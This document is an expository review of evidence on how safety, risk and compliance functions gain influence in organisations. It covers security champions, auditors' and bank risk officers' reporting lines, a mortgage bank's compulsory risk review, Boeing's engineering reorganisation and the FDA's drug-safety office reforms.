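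By the end, the team had recorded 15 security problems besides the compliance tasks. It approved eight for repair and scheduled six. Engineers began to check inputs without being told, and one warned another team about a weakness in its application. When the specialist pointed out that a planned feature would be open to attack, the team shelved the design.

Security still came second to other work. The lead engineer agreed to schedule some of the repairs but then suggested adding "some real tickets" as well, and urgent customer requests later displaced two repairs.

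The specialist had already worked with the team for more than 18 months and had reported some of these problems before, to little interest, so embedding alone does not explain the improvement. Managers had since made security an official goal, the specialist had joined a company-wide security group, and the whole team was now discussing its own flaws. Tuladhar and colleagues think that the specialist's membership of the group made the team more receptive, because they began to see the advice as part of the specialist's job.

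The student, who had a background in security, also took part in the work, discovering one of the flaws and helping build demonstration attacks that the specialist had not previously had time to make. On a team of five, this extra help would have made a noticeable difference. The study explains well how embedded staff can change a team's habits, but it followed only one team and did not measure whether the finished products were harder to attack.

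### Security champions

Few companies can afford a security specialist in every team. Many instead appoint security champions, who are developers or other employees that take on security work alongside their normal job. Champions understand the team's work and are already familiar to their colleagues. But they usually have the same manager and deadlines as the rest of the team, so they are about the least independent kind of safety staff.

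*Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (Becker, Parkin and Sasse, 2017) criticises how companies use security champions. Companies tend to treat a champion as a local representative of the security department who promotes its policy. The paper argues that champions should also tell the department when a rule doesn't work.

A survey at one large company asked employees what they would do when security rules got in the way of a task. The 608 responses analysed showed that attitudes differed between divisions. In sales, people mostly relied on the company's rules and systems. In operations, more than half of the employees with the most active approach to security gave answers suggesting they thought their own actions made little difference. A security champion who only repeated the policy would probably achieve little with them.

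The rule-followers added optional written comments about 25% of the time, compared with 43% for employees who preferred to find their own solutions. A company that picks its most obedient employees as champions may therefore be picking the people least likely to report that a rule is unworkable. This is only a hint, because commenting on a survey is much easier than confronting a security department. The survey also did not cover working champions or test whether they make a company more secure.

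Champions are also easy to lose. Lopez and colleagues interviewed a developer who had learned a lot about security in an earlier job but no longer had time for it after a promotion. The developer was happy to fix security holes that others found, but said, "I am not looking for these holes". Unless someone has made security part of a champion's workload, a promotion or a busy month can unintentionally end the arrangement.

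### Three compromises

Some arrangements try to combine closeness with independence. None has strong evidence behind it.

| Arrangement | Evidence so far | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A central department hires, pays and promotes staff who work inside product teams | The health physicists in Huising's study come close; Woods supports it by argument | Staff may still side with the people they see every day |
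| People rotate between safety and product jobs | Only the theory of Landier and colleagues, which counts against some forms of it | Safety staff go easy on a future employer |
| A separate reviewer gives final approval | Advisers to NASA proposed it, but did not test it | The reviewer sees the project too late |

Central hiring and pay most directly address what went wrong at Wells Fargo, where the risk officer reported to the head of the division. They can't prevent friendships between safety staff and the product team, or the gradual change in standards that Waldman found among privacy staff. The central department also has to judge people whose work it rarely sees. If it relies on the product manager's opinion for promotions, the manager regains much of the control the arrangement was meant to remove.

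Rotation gives safety staff first-hand knowledge of the product and gives product staff some sympathy for the reviewers. The danger arises when reviewers want or expect to work with the people they review. A risk manager who wants a trader's job has a reason to please traders, and that hope is the side payment in the third row of the earlier table. An engineer who spends a year in the safety team before returning to the same product manager is in a similar position. A company could reduce the problem by sending people back to a different division, though their knowledge of the product would go with them. The second head of risk at Fraser Bank, who had worked in the unit that fought the first team's charges, may be an example of what can go wrong.

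The idea of a final reviewer comes from a task force that examined the shuttle programme in 2002. Before each launch, NASA and its main contractor had to certify that the shuttle was ready. The task force wanted an independent safety group to hold a third "key", so that no launch could go ahead without the group's approval. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not consider this a perfect solution, but agreed that an independent group should be able to stop preparations for a launch and to step in during a flight if something went wrong.

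A final reviewer took no part in the earlier compromises and so has no need to defend them, but by then few easy changes remain. Embedded staff could advise the engineers early and pass what they learn to the reviewer, but, as in Adams and Ferreira's model of company boards, engineers may tell the adviser less if they know that the reviewer will hear it.

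## Does it matter whom the safety function reports to, and whether it can stop a project?

A reporting line determines who hears a safety officer's bad news and who can dismiss the officer for it. The power to stop a project determines whether it can go ahead over the officer's objection. After a failure, investigators tend to recommend a reporting line that bypasses the managers under review, as the directors of Wells Fargo did. The evidence that this reduces risk is weak, and one experiment suggests that it can make staff report less. The evidence is stronger for compulsory review by someone who can refuse approval, although the best of it comes from mortgages at a single bank.

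### Auditors who answer to the board

Most of the experiments on reporting lines involve internal auditors, who often have two bosses. A manager handles their budget and daily affairs, but they report their findings to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's accounts. According to NeuGroup's *Internal Audit Debate* (2022), the manager is the chief financial officer at more than three-quarters of US listed companies, although a similar share of internal auditors think the chief executive would be ideal. The argument for reporting to the audit committee is that auditors who suspect managers of fraud need someone else to tell.

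*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) tested that argument on 172 experienced internal auditors, who reported either to management or directly to the audit committee. Those who reported to the committee rated the risk of fraud lower. They also saw more personal risk in reporting a high fraud risk to the committee than to management. Reporting directly to the board could therefore leave it with a more favorable view of the risk than managers have.

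One plausible reason is that an auditor can raise a suspicion quietly with a manager and drop it if it is wrong. A committee of directors will want explanations from everybody, including the auditor, who then has to keep working with the managers the warning embarrassed. Nobody's career depended on their answers in the experiment, so the ratings mainly show what auditors expect to happen to people who bring bad news.

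Later experiments have given mixed results. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, gave 79 internal auditors a case in which management wanted a major investment and the audit committee did not. Some imagined working at a company that uses internal audit as a training ground, where promising employees spend a few years before moving into management. At that company, auditors who reported to senior managers gave risk ratings closer to what the managers wanted. Where audit was not a training ground, the reporting line did not significantly affect the ratings. This fits the model by Landier and colleagues, in which a risk manager who hopes for a trader's job approves too much.

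Hoos and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that auditors recommended the investment more warmly to the committee than to management, even though it was management that wanted it. This agrees with the earlier finding that auditors tone down bad news for the board.

Other experiments found no such effects. For *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (2020), Chacko surveyed auditors in the United States and India. Career auditors and future managers gave similar ratings of fraud risk, whether they reported to the chair of the audit committee or to the chief financial officer. In the Australian experiment in *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam, 2009), a strong relationship with the audit committee did not appear to affect auditors' willingness to report. Neither study repeated the 2010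 experiment exactly, so the 2010 result is best treated as a warning about a possible side effect.

Auditors' judgements also depend on things other than whom they report to. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) found that auditors were less likely to call a problem a material weakness, the most serious category, if it concerned the example set by top managers rather than a particular procedure. In *The Importance of the Chief Audit Executive's Communication*, auditors' judgements changed depending on whether their chief emphasised cutting costs or effective controls. Reporting directly to the board may not help a safety team much if its head has already let staff know which findings are welcome.

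Outsiders have more faith in reporting to the board than these results justify. In *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention*, James surveyed lending officers, who thought an audit department that reported to senior management was less able to prevent fraudulent accounts than one that reported only to the audit committee. A company could therefore gain credibility by having its auditors report only to the audit committee, even if the change made them more timid.

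### Risk officers in the 2008 crisis

The best-known statistical study of reporting lines is *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012). It records how 85 large American banks had organised their risk management at the end of 2006, then follows their share prices from July 2007 to December 2008. The share prices fell by an average of 26% over that period.

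After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, the study found that returns were about 24 percentage points higher than at other banks when the chief risk officer reported directly to the board, and about 28 points lower when the officer reported to the chief executive. Each difference was roughly as large as the average loss.

But only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one unusual bank in either group could change the result a good deal. The comparison group also included banks with no chief risk officer. Taken literally, the estimates imply that appointing a risk officer under the chief executive, rather than having none, reduced a bank's value by a quarter, which seems unlikely. The few banks that chose this arrangement probably differed in some way that the study did not measure. Aebi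 and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid statistical method for ruling this out.

Their other results also count against judging a risk function by its rank. In a larger group of 372 banks, having the chief risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. In the smaller group, the main estimates showed that banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met at least seven times a year. The average was about four.

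Share prices are also an imperfect measure of safety because they reflect shareholders' gains and losses. A risk officer who kept a bank out of profitable but dangerous business would have looked like a burden until 2007. Aebi and colleagues themselves warn that a stronger risk officer may reduce a bank's performance in normal years.

### Strong functions or careful banks?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, had better data on a related question. They followed 72 American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and scored the strength of each group's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combines six items:

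- whether the group has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance
- whether that committee meets more often than average.

Reporting lines are not on the list, so the study measures status more than independence. Ellul and Yerramilli compared the scores with tail risk, a bank's average loss in share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher, meaning a clearly stronger risk function than usual, had 5% to 13% lower tail risk the following year. That would reduce the typical loss on those days from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. In 2007 and 2008, banks with stronger risk functions also had fewer bad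 loans and higher profits.

Ellul and Yerramilli's data do not support one obvious explanation for the crisis results, that banks with strong risk functions held fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. The link was no longer significant once they accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

The main difficulty is that careful banks may choose both a strong risk department and safe assets. Suppose a country has 50 careful banks and 50 bold ones. In a crisis, the careful banks lose 2% of their assets and the bold ones lose 6%, whether or not they have a strong risk department. But 40 of the careful banks have one, compared with 10 of the bold banks. The 50 banks with strong departments then lose 2.8% on average, and the other 50 lose 5.2%. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that strong departments nearly halve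 losses.

The bias can also make risk functions look less useful than they are, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire good risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some sign of this, since banks that traded more derivatives had stronger risk functions.

To find out which pattern was more common, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at what banks did after heavy losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks with the worst losses did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks did, as they should have if they chose those functions to match their risks. Their risk functions were still weaker than other banks' in the following decade. This suggests that some banks have a bolder culture and keep it, which makes the problem of careful banks a serious one.

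Comparing each bank with itself in other years removes the effect of any cultural differences that stay the same. The link between strong functions and low risk remained in this comparison, which produced the 13% estimate. The comparison can't account for changes in attitude, because a bank whose leaders become more cautious after a scare may sell risky assets and promote its chief risk officer in the same year. Further tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli call the two explanations very difficult to separate.

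### When the law makes banks appoint risk officers

A new law can help separate them, because it forces banks that had not wanted a risk function to create one. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Banks with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), the researchers' summary of their own study, compares banks that had to create these roles with banks that already had them, and banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

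The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis on data from 2005 to 2018, using risk measures that included share price swings and bad loans. Risk at the affected banks was significantly lower in 3% of the versions, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%. The researchers conclude that the compulsory committees and risk officers had no effect on risk. An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), found that risk fell after the law passed, but the new roles did not explain the fall.

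This could mean that strong risk functions are merely a habit of careful banks, or that they work only where the bank's leaders want them to, since a reluctant bank can appoint a risk officer and then ignore the advice. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also provides more evidence about committees than about risk officers, because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for a comparison there.

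Lower risk may be the wrong test of a risk committee. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues) argues that a committee can be valuable without making a bank safer, and finds that many large, complex banks had set one up before the law required it. A good committee might find that the bank is taking too little risk, though legislators presumably did not pass the law to encourage banks to take more. *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd Frank Act* (Degl'Innocenti and Zhou, 2023) finds that complex banks affected by the Act increased their credit risk, and suggests that weaker and less independent risk functions may be part of the reason.

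### Rules on reporting lines and dismissal

Other rules specify the reporting line or protect the officer's job. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires many organisations to have a data protection officer. Under Article 38, the organisation must involve the officer in data protection issues in good time and provide the resources the job needs. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interest. Germany goes further and generally allows dismissal only for a serious reason. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2022 that a country may add such protection as long as it does not undermine the regulation's aims.

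Protection from dismissal more directly addresses the fear that Norman and colleagues found than a new reporting line does. An auditor who feels threatened by the audit committee gains nothing from reporting to it more often, but might speak more freely if neither the committee nor management could retaliate. This protection is limited, because a company can still isolate an officer it can't dismiss. Under the GDPR, the officer also advises and monitors, while the organisation makes the decision.

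Organisations do not always follow Article 38. In 2023, data protection authorities in 25 European countries and institutions carried out a joint inquiry, which drew more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board reported afterwards that some officers had too few resources, had conflicting duties or did not report to top management. In 2020, the Belgian authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. The authority might also have objected to the chief risk officer at Electroworks, who held two such jobs and switched between them.

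The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, says in its current governance principles, published in 2015, that a bank's chief risk officer should have direct access to the board or its risk committee and no responsibility for running a business line. The board or the committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. If the officer leaves the post, the bank should say so publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A chief executive could still push out an inconvenient risk officer, but the public and the supervisor would know about the departure.

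Most large banks fell short of this standard before the financial crisis. Aebi and colleagues cite a 2007 survey of 20 large banks, most of which had a chief risk officer. The officer's position and reporting line did not ensure enough access to the chief executive and the board, and most of the risk committees met very infrequently. Banks created the post much faster than they gave it standing. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, the share of banking groups with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008, but in 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them.

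The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services gives similar advice to hospitals and other health care providers. In voluntary guidance issued in 2023, it recommended that the compliance officer report to the board, or to the chief executive with independent access to the board. It also advised that the officer should not lead or report to the legal or finance department, presumably because lawyers have to defend the organisation and finance staff want the revenue that a compliance officer may have to question.

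### Boeing's engineers

Boeing changed whom its engineers reported to after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Its senior engineers had answered mainly to the business leaders of each aircraft programme, who had costs and delivery dates to worry about. In September 2019, the board recommended that engineers throughout the company report to the chief engineer, who would report to the chief executive. Boeing adopted the change and created a new safety organisation under the chief engineer.

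The results are hard to judge because so much else changed at Boeing in the same period, including the chief executive and the regulator's level of scrutiny. The most useful outside evidence is a February 2024 report from an expert panel that the US Federal Aviation Administration convened on Congress's instructions. The panel looked closely at Boeing employees who check aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf. It found that a further reorganisation of their management had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and layoff decisions.

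A month before the report, a panel had blown out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The accident is weak evidence against the 2019 reform, because the reform concerned engineers' design decisions and the missing bolts were a factory error. It does show that much of an aircraft's safety depends on work outside the chief engineer's reporting line.

### Access without understanding

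Security chiefs have gained access to senior leaders, but not always influence. For *Beyond the Firewall*, a 2026 University of Cambridge report, Learmount interviewed 23 security chiefs, directors, regulators and other specialists. Many described relations between security chiefs and boards as strained. Boards tended to focus on compliance and financial risk, while security chiefs struggled with technical problems and operational disruptions.

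The report cites a survey by the software company Splunk, in which 82% of CISOs said they dealt directly with the chief executive. In the same survey, 44% of CISOs thought they adequately explained the progress of security work to the board, but only 29% of board members agreed. Most of the CISOs were therefore dissatisfied with these explanations too. Splunk sells security software and a cybersecurity company wrote the report's foreword, but neither source has an obvious reason to exaggerate this disagreement.

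Learmount recommends training for both sides and a shared vocabulary. These could make the meetings more useful, but a director who fully understands a warning may still prefer the profitable option. The security chief would then need either a persuasive argument or the power to stop the project to change the decision.

### A compulsory second opinion

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), a study of about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank, provides the best estimate of what the power to stop a project can achieve. The bank had deliberately given its loan officers and risk managers opposing goals. Loan officers earned more if they lent more. Risk managers received a fixed salary, and colleagues blamed them if too many borrowers defaulted.

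Berg could measure the effect of review because the bank used a mechanical rule to decide which applications needed it. A computer rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 12 (worst), and the bank also looked at the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Loan officers could approve the safer combinations alone. The others went to a risk manager, who could refuse them. In May 2009, the bank extended the rule, as described in Berg's working paper of 2014:

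| Loan as a share of the property's value | Needed a risk manager's approval before May 2009 | Needed it from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 72% | None | None |
| 72% to 90% | None | Rating 8 |
| 90% to 100% | None | Ratings 6 to 8 |
| Over 100% | All | All |

The bank rejected applicants with a rating of 9 or worse automatically.

This allowed two comparisons, the first of which was over time. Defaults at the bank fell after May 2009 partly because the economy improved, so Berg compared the fall among the newly reviewed types of loan with the fall among types whose treatment had not changed. The odds of default within two years fell by almost 60% more in the newly reviewed group. In an invented example, if a better economy alone would have cut defaults from 8% to 6%, review would have cut them further, to about 2.6%. The drop came suddenly in May 2009, so a gradual cause such as the recovery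 is unlikely to explain it.

The other comparison is between applicants on either side of the line. After May 2009, among loans for 90% to 100% of the property's value, a risk manager reviewed applicants with a rating of 6 but not those with a rating of 5. Applicants rated 6 looked slightly riskier, yet only 2.54% of their loans defaulted, compared with 4.36% for those rated 5. After allowing for the usual rise in defaults as ratings worsen, Berg estimates that review reduced the default rate by about 2.8 percentage points. Before the bank extended the rule, there was no such drop between ratings 5 and 6.

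Loan officers could try to avoid review by changing an applicant's details until the rating improved. The bank's computer stored every attempt, so Berg repeated the analysis with the details the loan officer had entered first. With the statistical method used for this check, the estimate fell from 3.3 points to 2.9, which suggests that some loan officers manipulated the ratings but that this explains little of the effect.

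### How often the reviewers refused

Risk managers at the bank could halve defaults while agreeing with the loan officer to approve about 80% of the applications they reviewed. If 5% of the applicants would otherwise have defaulted, and the whole improvement came from refusals, then the rejected fifth would have had a default rate of 15% over two years, or 7.5% a year. The bank expected to recover about 69% of the money when a reviewed loan went bad, so it would have lost about 2.3% a year on those loans, more than its average margin of about 1%.

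Some of the improvement may have come from loan officers' choices before review. In slides for a 2014 conference in Chicago, Berg compared risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints. The devil's advocate rarely defeated a candidate, but the prospect of his objections discouraged weak proposals. If loan officers at the bank also stopped putting forward their worst applicants, the rejected loans need not have been as bad as the improvement suggests. Landier and colleagues' model predicts that traders who face an independent risk manager will hold back their worst proposals too.

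Several features of the bank's system probably made refusals easier to accept. Each loan officer dealt with the same risk manager every time and usually had an answer within a day or two. The risk managers had an unwritten commitment to accept a certain share of applications, so loan officers knew that the risk managers could not refuse everything. In one case, a risk manager rejected a loan for an old house because neither the applicants nor the loan officer had allowed for the cost of repairs. A refusal like that gives the loan officer a specific reason and something to check next time. But these features did not vary within the study, so Berg's results can't show how much each contributed.

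### The limits of the mortgage evidence

DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, a response to Berg's work, asks why the bank did not extend the rule sooner. The bank extended it in a downturn, when defaults were high. In a boom, it might lose more from the business it turns away than it saves by preventing defaults. DeYoung adds that the study does not show what happened to the bank's earnings and growth, or whether more loan officers left. Berg's estimate that the rejected loans would have lost money partly answers this, but only for loans near the rule's cutoff.

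Review can also cause harm that default rates don't show. Berg cites an earlier study in which loan officers responded to risk managers' controls by exaggerating information that was hard to verify, such as their impression of a borrower. This is direct evidence that people are not fully truthful with a strict reviewer. The bank in Berg's study could limit the harm because its risk managers received income statements and property appraisals as well as the loan officer's opinion.

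Mortgage decisions are also unusually easy to review. The bank handled thousands of similar applications, and within two years it knew which borrowers had stopped paying. Risk managers could learn from that record, and loan officers could see that the refusals had some basis. Safety teams that deal with rare accidents seldom get such a record.

Berg compared review by someone who could refuse a loan with no review, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect depended on the power to refuse. If the reviewers could only have given warnings, loan officers might have dropped the worst applications, or ignored the warnings because they wanted the bonus. A bank could find out by sending half of its borderline applications to risk managers who can refuse them and the other half to risk managers who can only advise. If both halves had the same default rate, the effect would have come from the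 second opinion, and the bank could let loan officers keep the final decision.

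## What happened to the influence of drug safety staff?

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the staff who monitored medicines after approval advised a different office, which decided whether to take their advice. Unlike the risk managers at Berg's mortgage bank, who could refuse a loan, they could only give advice. After a scandal in 2004, Congress and the FDA tried to give the safety staff more influence, and auditors returned several times to see what had changed.

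Drug safety staff practise pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm. Medicines go through clinical trials before they are sold, but most trials have too few patients to reveal rare harms and end too soon to reveal slow ones. If a medicine causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including any cases, while a million users would have about 100 cases. Trials also leave out many of the people who will later take the medicine, such as those with other illnesses. Safety staff therefore keep watching after approval. They read reports of suspected harm from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and search medical and insurance records to see whether people who take the medicine fall ill more often than others.

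Such reports work better for rare illnesses than for common ones. Several cases of liver failure among young adults will attract attention, but a heart attack in a 75-year-old may have nothing to do with the medicine. Many cases also go unreported, so safety staff can't tell from the reports alone how common a harm is.

### Vioxx and the office that could only advise

In September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis, because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. That November David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's safety office, told senators that the agency as then organised could not protect the country from another Vioxx. Two committee chairmen asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the FDA dealt with medicines already on sale.

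GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006) describes two unequal offices. The Office of New Drugs approved medicines and decided whether to add warnings to them, restrict their use or seek their withdrawal. The safety office analysed harm from medicines and sent its findings to the approving office. In 2005, the approving office had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million, while the safety office had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million. Fees from drug companies covered more than half of the approving office's spending and came with deadlines for reviewing new medicines, but old medicines had no comparable deadlines.

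The approving office also chose most of the questions the safety office studied. In 2004, it requested 71% of the roughly 600 analyses completed by the safety office's main monitoring unit. The unit started only 7% on its own initiative, and that share had been falling.

Staff in the safety office said some of their analyses disappeared into a "black hole" because the approving office replied late or never. The safety office's own managers could not say how often the FDA followed their staff's advice. When GAO asked for a summary of the safety actions that staff had recommended in 2004, the office could not produce one because it had not kept track of them. The office had also gone through eight directors in ten years, four of them temporary.

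Advice from safety staff could take months to have an effect, as it did with Bextra, another arthritis painkiller. In March 2004, safety staff recommended the strongest kind of warning on the label after finding that serious skin reactions were 8 to 13 times as common with Bextra as with similar medicines. The approving office disagreed at first and asked for another comparison, then accepted the warning about five months later. In 2005, the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw Bextra, partly because of the skin reactions.

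The approving office could also decide who heard the safety staff's views. In 2002, safety staff concluded that Arava, a medicine for rheumatoid arthritis, should come off the market because it could severely damage the liver. The head of the approving office's division responsible for Arava objected that safety staff should not have made a recommendation. When outside experts met to discuss Arava the next year, that division presented its own analysis and did not let the safety staff present theirs. In 2004, the approving office stopped a safety scientist from presenting an analysis that linked antidepressants to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children.

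The approving office had scientific reasons in both cases. It thought safety staff had counted some Arava patients who did not have acute liver failure or whose liver failure had another cause. It considered the antidepressant analysis too preliminary because companies might have classified suicidal behaviour inconsistently. But the outside experts could have weighed those objections themselves. The heads of the approving office and of the FDA's drug centre later told GAO that restricting the scientist's presentation had been a mistake.

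GAO did not judge who was right about the science, and it warned that its four detailed cases might not be typical. Staff in both offices said they usually agreed. Vioxx is a weaker example of ignored advice than its reputation suggests. In 2001, safety staff reviewed reports of heart problems among Vioxx users and concluded that the data did not establish that the drug caused them. The clearer warning came from the manufacturer's own trial, in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on another painkiller. A more powerful safety office might have demanded a better study, but the FDA usually lacked the authority to require one once a medicine was on sale.

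Staff in the approving office called the safety office's analyses too long and too academic, and criticised its methods. These complaints were about how useful its advice was. The safety office had no power to block anything, so, like the ethics staff at technology companies, it was weak without having a reputation as a blocker.

### Shared authority instead of separation

Some members of Congress wanted a separate drug safety office. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, rejected that idea in *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), first released in September 2006. According to the trade journal Applied Clinical Trials, the committee believed that polarisation between the two offices had marginalised safety staff. In its slides for the National Academies, the committee proposed putting a safety office member on each team that reviews a new medicine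 and giving the two offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval.

There is a good argument for joint authority, because a decision to withdraw a medicine depends on its benefits as well as its harms, and the approving office knows more about the disease and the alternatives. A separate office that heard only about harms might withdraw medicines that some patients badly need. It would also lose contact with the people who had read the original trials, much as the central security team at the British consultancy lost contact with its engineers. The drawback is that two offices with equal say can deadlock, and then somebody else has to decide.

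Part of the disagreement was about what counts as evidence. The committee found that the approving office's staff, many of them physicians, trusted randomised trials and often regarded data from medical records and reports as "soft", while safety staff gave the same data great weight. Closer contact might help each side understand the other, but a manager who distrusts a whole type of evidence can still reject every analysis based on it.

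In 2007, Congress passed a drug safety law that let the FDA require companies to study a suspected harm, change a label or carry out a plan to manage a risk. The FDA could fine companies that refused. These powers belonged to the agency as a whole, so they mainly strengthened whichever office signed its decisions. The law also required the FDA to consult the office responsible for the safety of approved drugs when making certain decisions about risk plans.

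The two offices then signed FDA's *Memorandum of Agreement*, which took effect in June 2008. It gave their views "equal weight" on significant safety issues and sent unresolved disagreements to the director of the drug centre, with a written record of both sides' views. The approving office kept most of the authority to sign decisions. The agreement was "entirely procedural in nature" and did not formally bind the FDA. Still, according to Pink Sheet's *Separate But Equal*, some drug companies worried that a more influential safety office would make the approval process less friendly.

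### What the auditors found afterwards

For GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009), auditors interviewed 52 experienced non-management staff, 22 from the approving office and 30 from the safety office. Of these, 39 said the safety office's influence had grown since 2006. Several safety staff reported that the approving office now always answered their analyses, even when it did not follow them. In the approving office, 14 staff considered the safety office an equal partner, but 17 of the safety staff said the approving office's view still carried more weight.

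The sample was small, and people may be more likely to call a relationship equal when they have more power in it. The safety staff's answers are probably more informative, because they had more reason to notice when colleagues ignored them. Even so, 18 of the 30 expected to become equal partners once the reforms were complete.

The main reforms that GAO followed had mixed results:

| Proposed change | What the FDA did |
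|---|---|
| Let the safety office decide on medicines' brand names | Transferred the decision in April 2009 |
| Let it decide on two types of safety study | Promised the transfer without a date; in 2012, called a transfer plan unnecessary |
| Track the safety office's advice and what followed | Built a database that, in 2009, could not summarise either |
| Make the procedure for scientific disputes more independent | In 2009, planned to leave the final decision with the drug centre's director |
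| Adopt a policy on major safety decisions | Dropped the draft because the process had changed |

Brand names matter because a pharmacist can confuse two medicines that sound alike. An official in the safety office said decisions on names became more consistent after that office took them over. An official in the approving office welcomed the change because that office knew little about names. So the approving office gave up a decision it didn't much want and kept the ones it had fought over, such as whether to withdraw a medicine.

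GAO's public list of recommendations makes the reforms look more complete than they were, at least in 2009. It marks the recommendations on tracking and disputes as implemented, although the 2009 audit found shortcomings in both.

Nobody had used the dispute procedure by July 2009, although 13 of the 52 staff had disagreed with an FDA decision that they thought might seriously harm public health. Seven of the 13 preferred to put their objection in the written record, six had not heard of the procedure, and three doubted its fairness. The FDA official in charge of the procedure thought that disputes didn't get that far because they were handled informally. None of the 13 said they had avoided the procedure because they preferred to talk informally with that official.

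The safety office's funding and staff grew much more than its authority to make decisions. Funding rose from about $31 million in 2006 to $71 million in 2008, and staff grew from 114 to 193. Because funding, staff, legal powers and procedures all changed at about the same time, the audits can't show which of them increased the office's influence. The audits also did not measure whether patients were safer.

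In 2012, the FDA told GAO that a plan for transferring further authority was no longer relevant. It said the safety office now coordinated the handling of safety problems, helped decide which were most urgent and led work on a new system for monitoring medicines through electronic health data. The office could plausibly have had influence through these roles without the authority to make final decisions, but this account is the FDA's own assessment of its reform.

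Records of the safety staff's influence remained poor. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2015) found that the FDA lacked reliable data on the safety problems it was supposed to be following. RAPS, a professional society for people in medical regulation, reported that the FDA had failed to formally track 144 problems. According to KSL's *Gov't watchdog*, the FDA said busy staff had put assessing possible harms ahead of administrative tracking. That is a sensible priority for an overworked scientist, but it leaves managers unable to see which warnings led to no action.

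In 2020, the FDA finalised a new procedure, *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)*. Any employee of the drug centre can open a case. A team then has six months to evaluate an important potential risk and 12 months to evaluate other potential risks. The team must include someone from the safety office if it reviews reports of harm or population studies. These deadlines remove one old handicap for safety work, since the approving office's deadlines once applied only to new medicines. The team still only makes recommendations, and whoever has authority to sign decides after considering them.

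A staff shortage could undo some of this. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency was still recovering in November from a mass departure of staff the year before. If the safety office has lost many people, its deadlines will be harder to meet, and its staff may again have to choose between assessing harms and recording them.

### The qualified person in European companies

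Drug companies have their own safety staff, and European Union law protects their position more directly. Every company with a licence to sell medicines in the EU must have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, who is responsible for its system for monitoring harm. A 2012 European Commission regulation requires the company to give this person enough authority to influence its safety activities and its quality system. The quality system is the set of procedures, training and checks that ensure staff collect reports of harm, assess them and send them to regulators on time.

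The word "influence" is weaker than "decide". The qualified person has no general right to stop a sales campaign, but can insist that the people running it pass on any reports of harm they receive. The law therefore gives the qualified person a clear say in how information flows and much less say in how the business is run.

Inspectors from national regulators check the qualified person's authority partly by reviewing documents. Each company keeps a master file on its safety system, which must describe the person's duties in a way that shows they have sufficient authority. The company also needs an organisation chart showing the person's position. Inspectors can then interview the qualified person and trace individual reports through the company. Under European guidance, they should look at whether the person can see audit results and performance figures and can act to improve compliance.

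Inspectors can check a job description much more easily than a working relationship. But they could learn more about the qualified person's influence by finding a case in which the marketing department opposed something that person wanted, then reading the correspondence to see who gave way.

Other countries have similar rules. In Israel, the company appoints the qualified person but the health ministry must approve the choice, according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, which makes it harder to appoint someone obviously unsuitable. According to *Knowledge, Attitude, Practice, and Barriers Toward Pharmacovigilance*, Saudi Arabia requires a full-time officer who lives in the country and treats sales and marketing employees as part of the safety system. Sales staff talk to doctors constantly, so they often have the first chance to hear about a harm.

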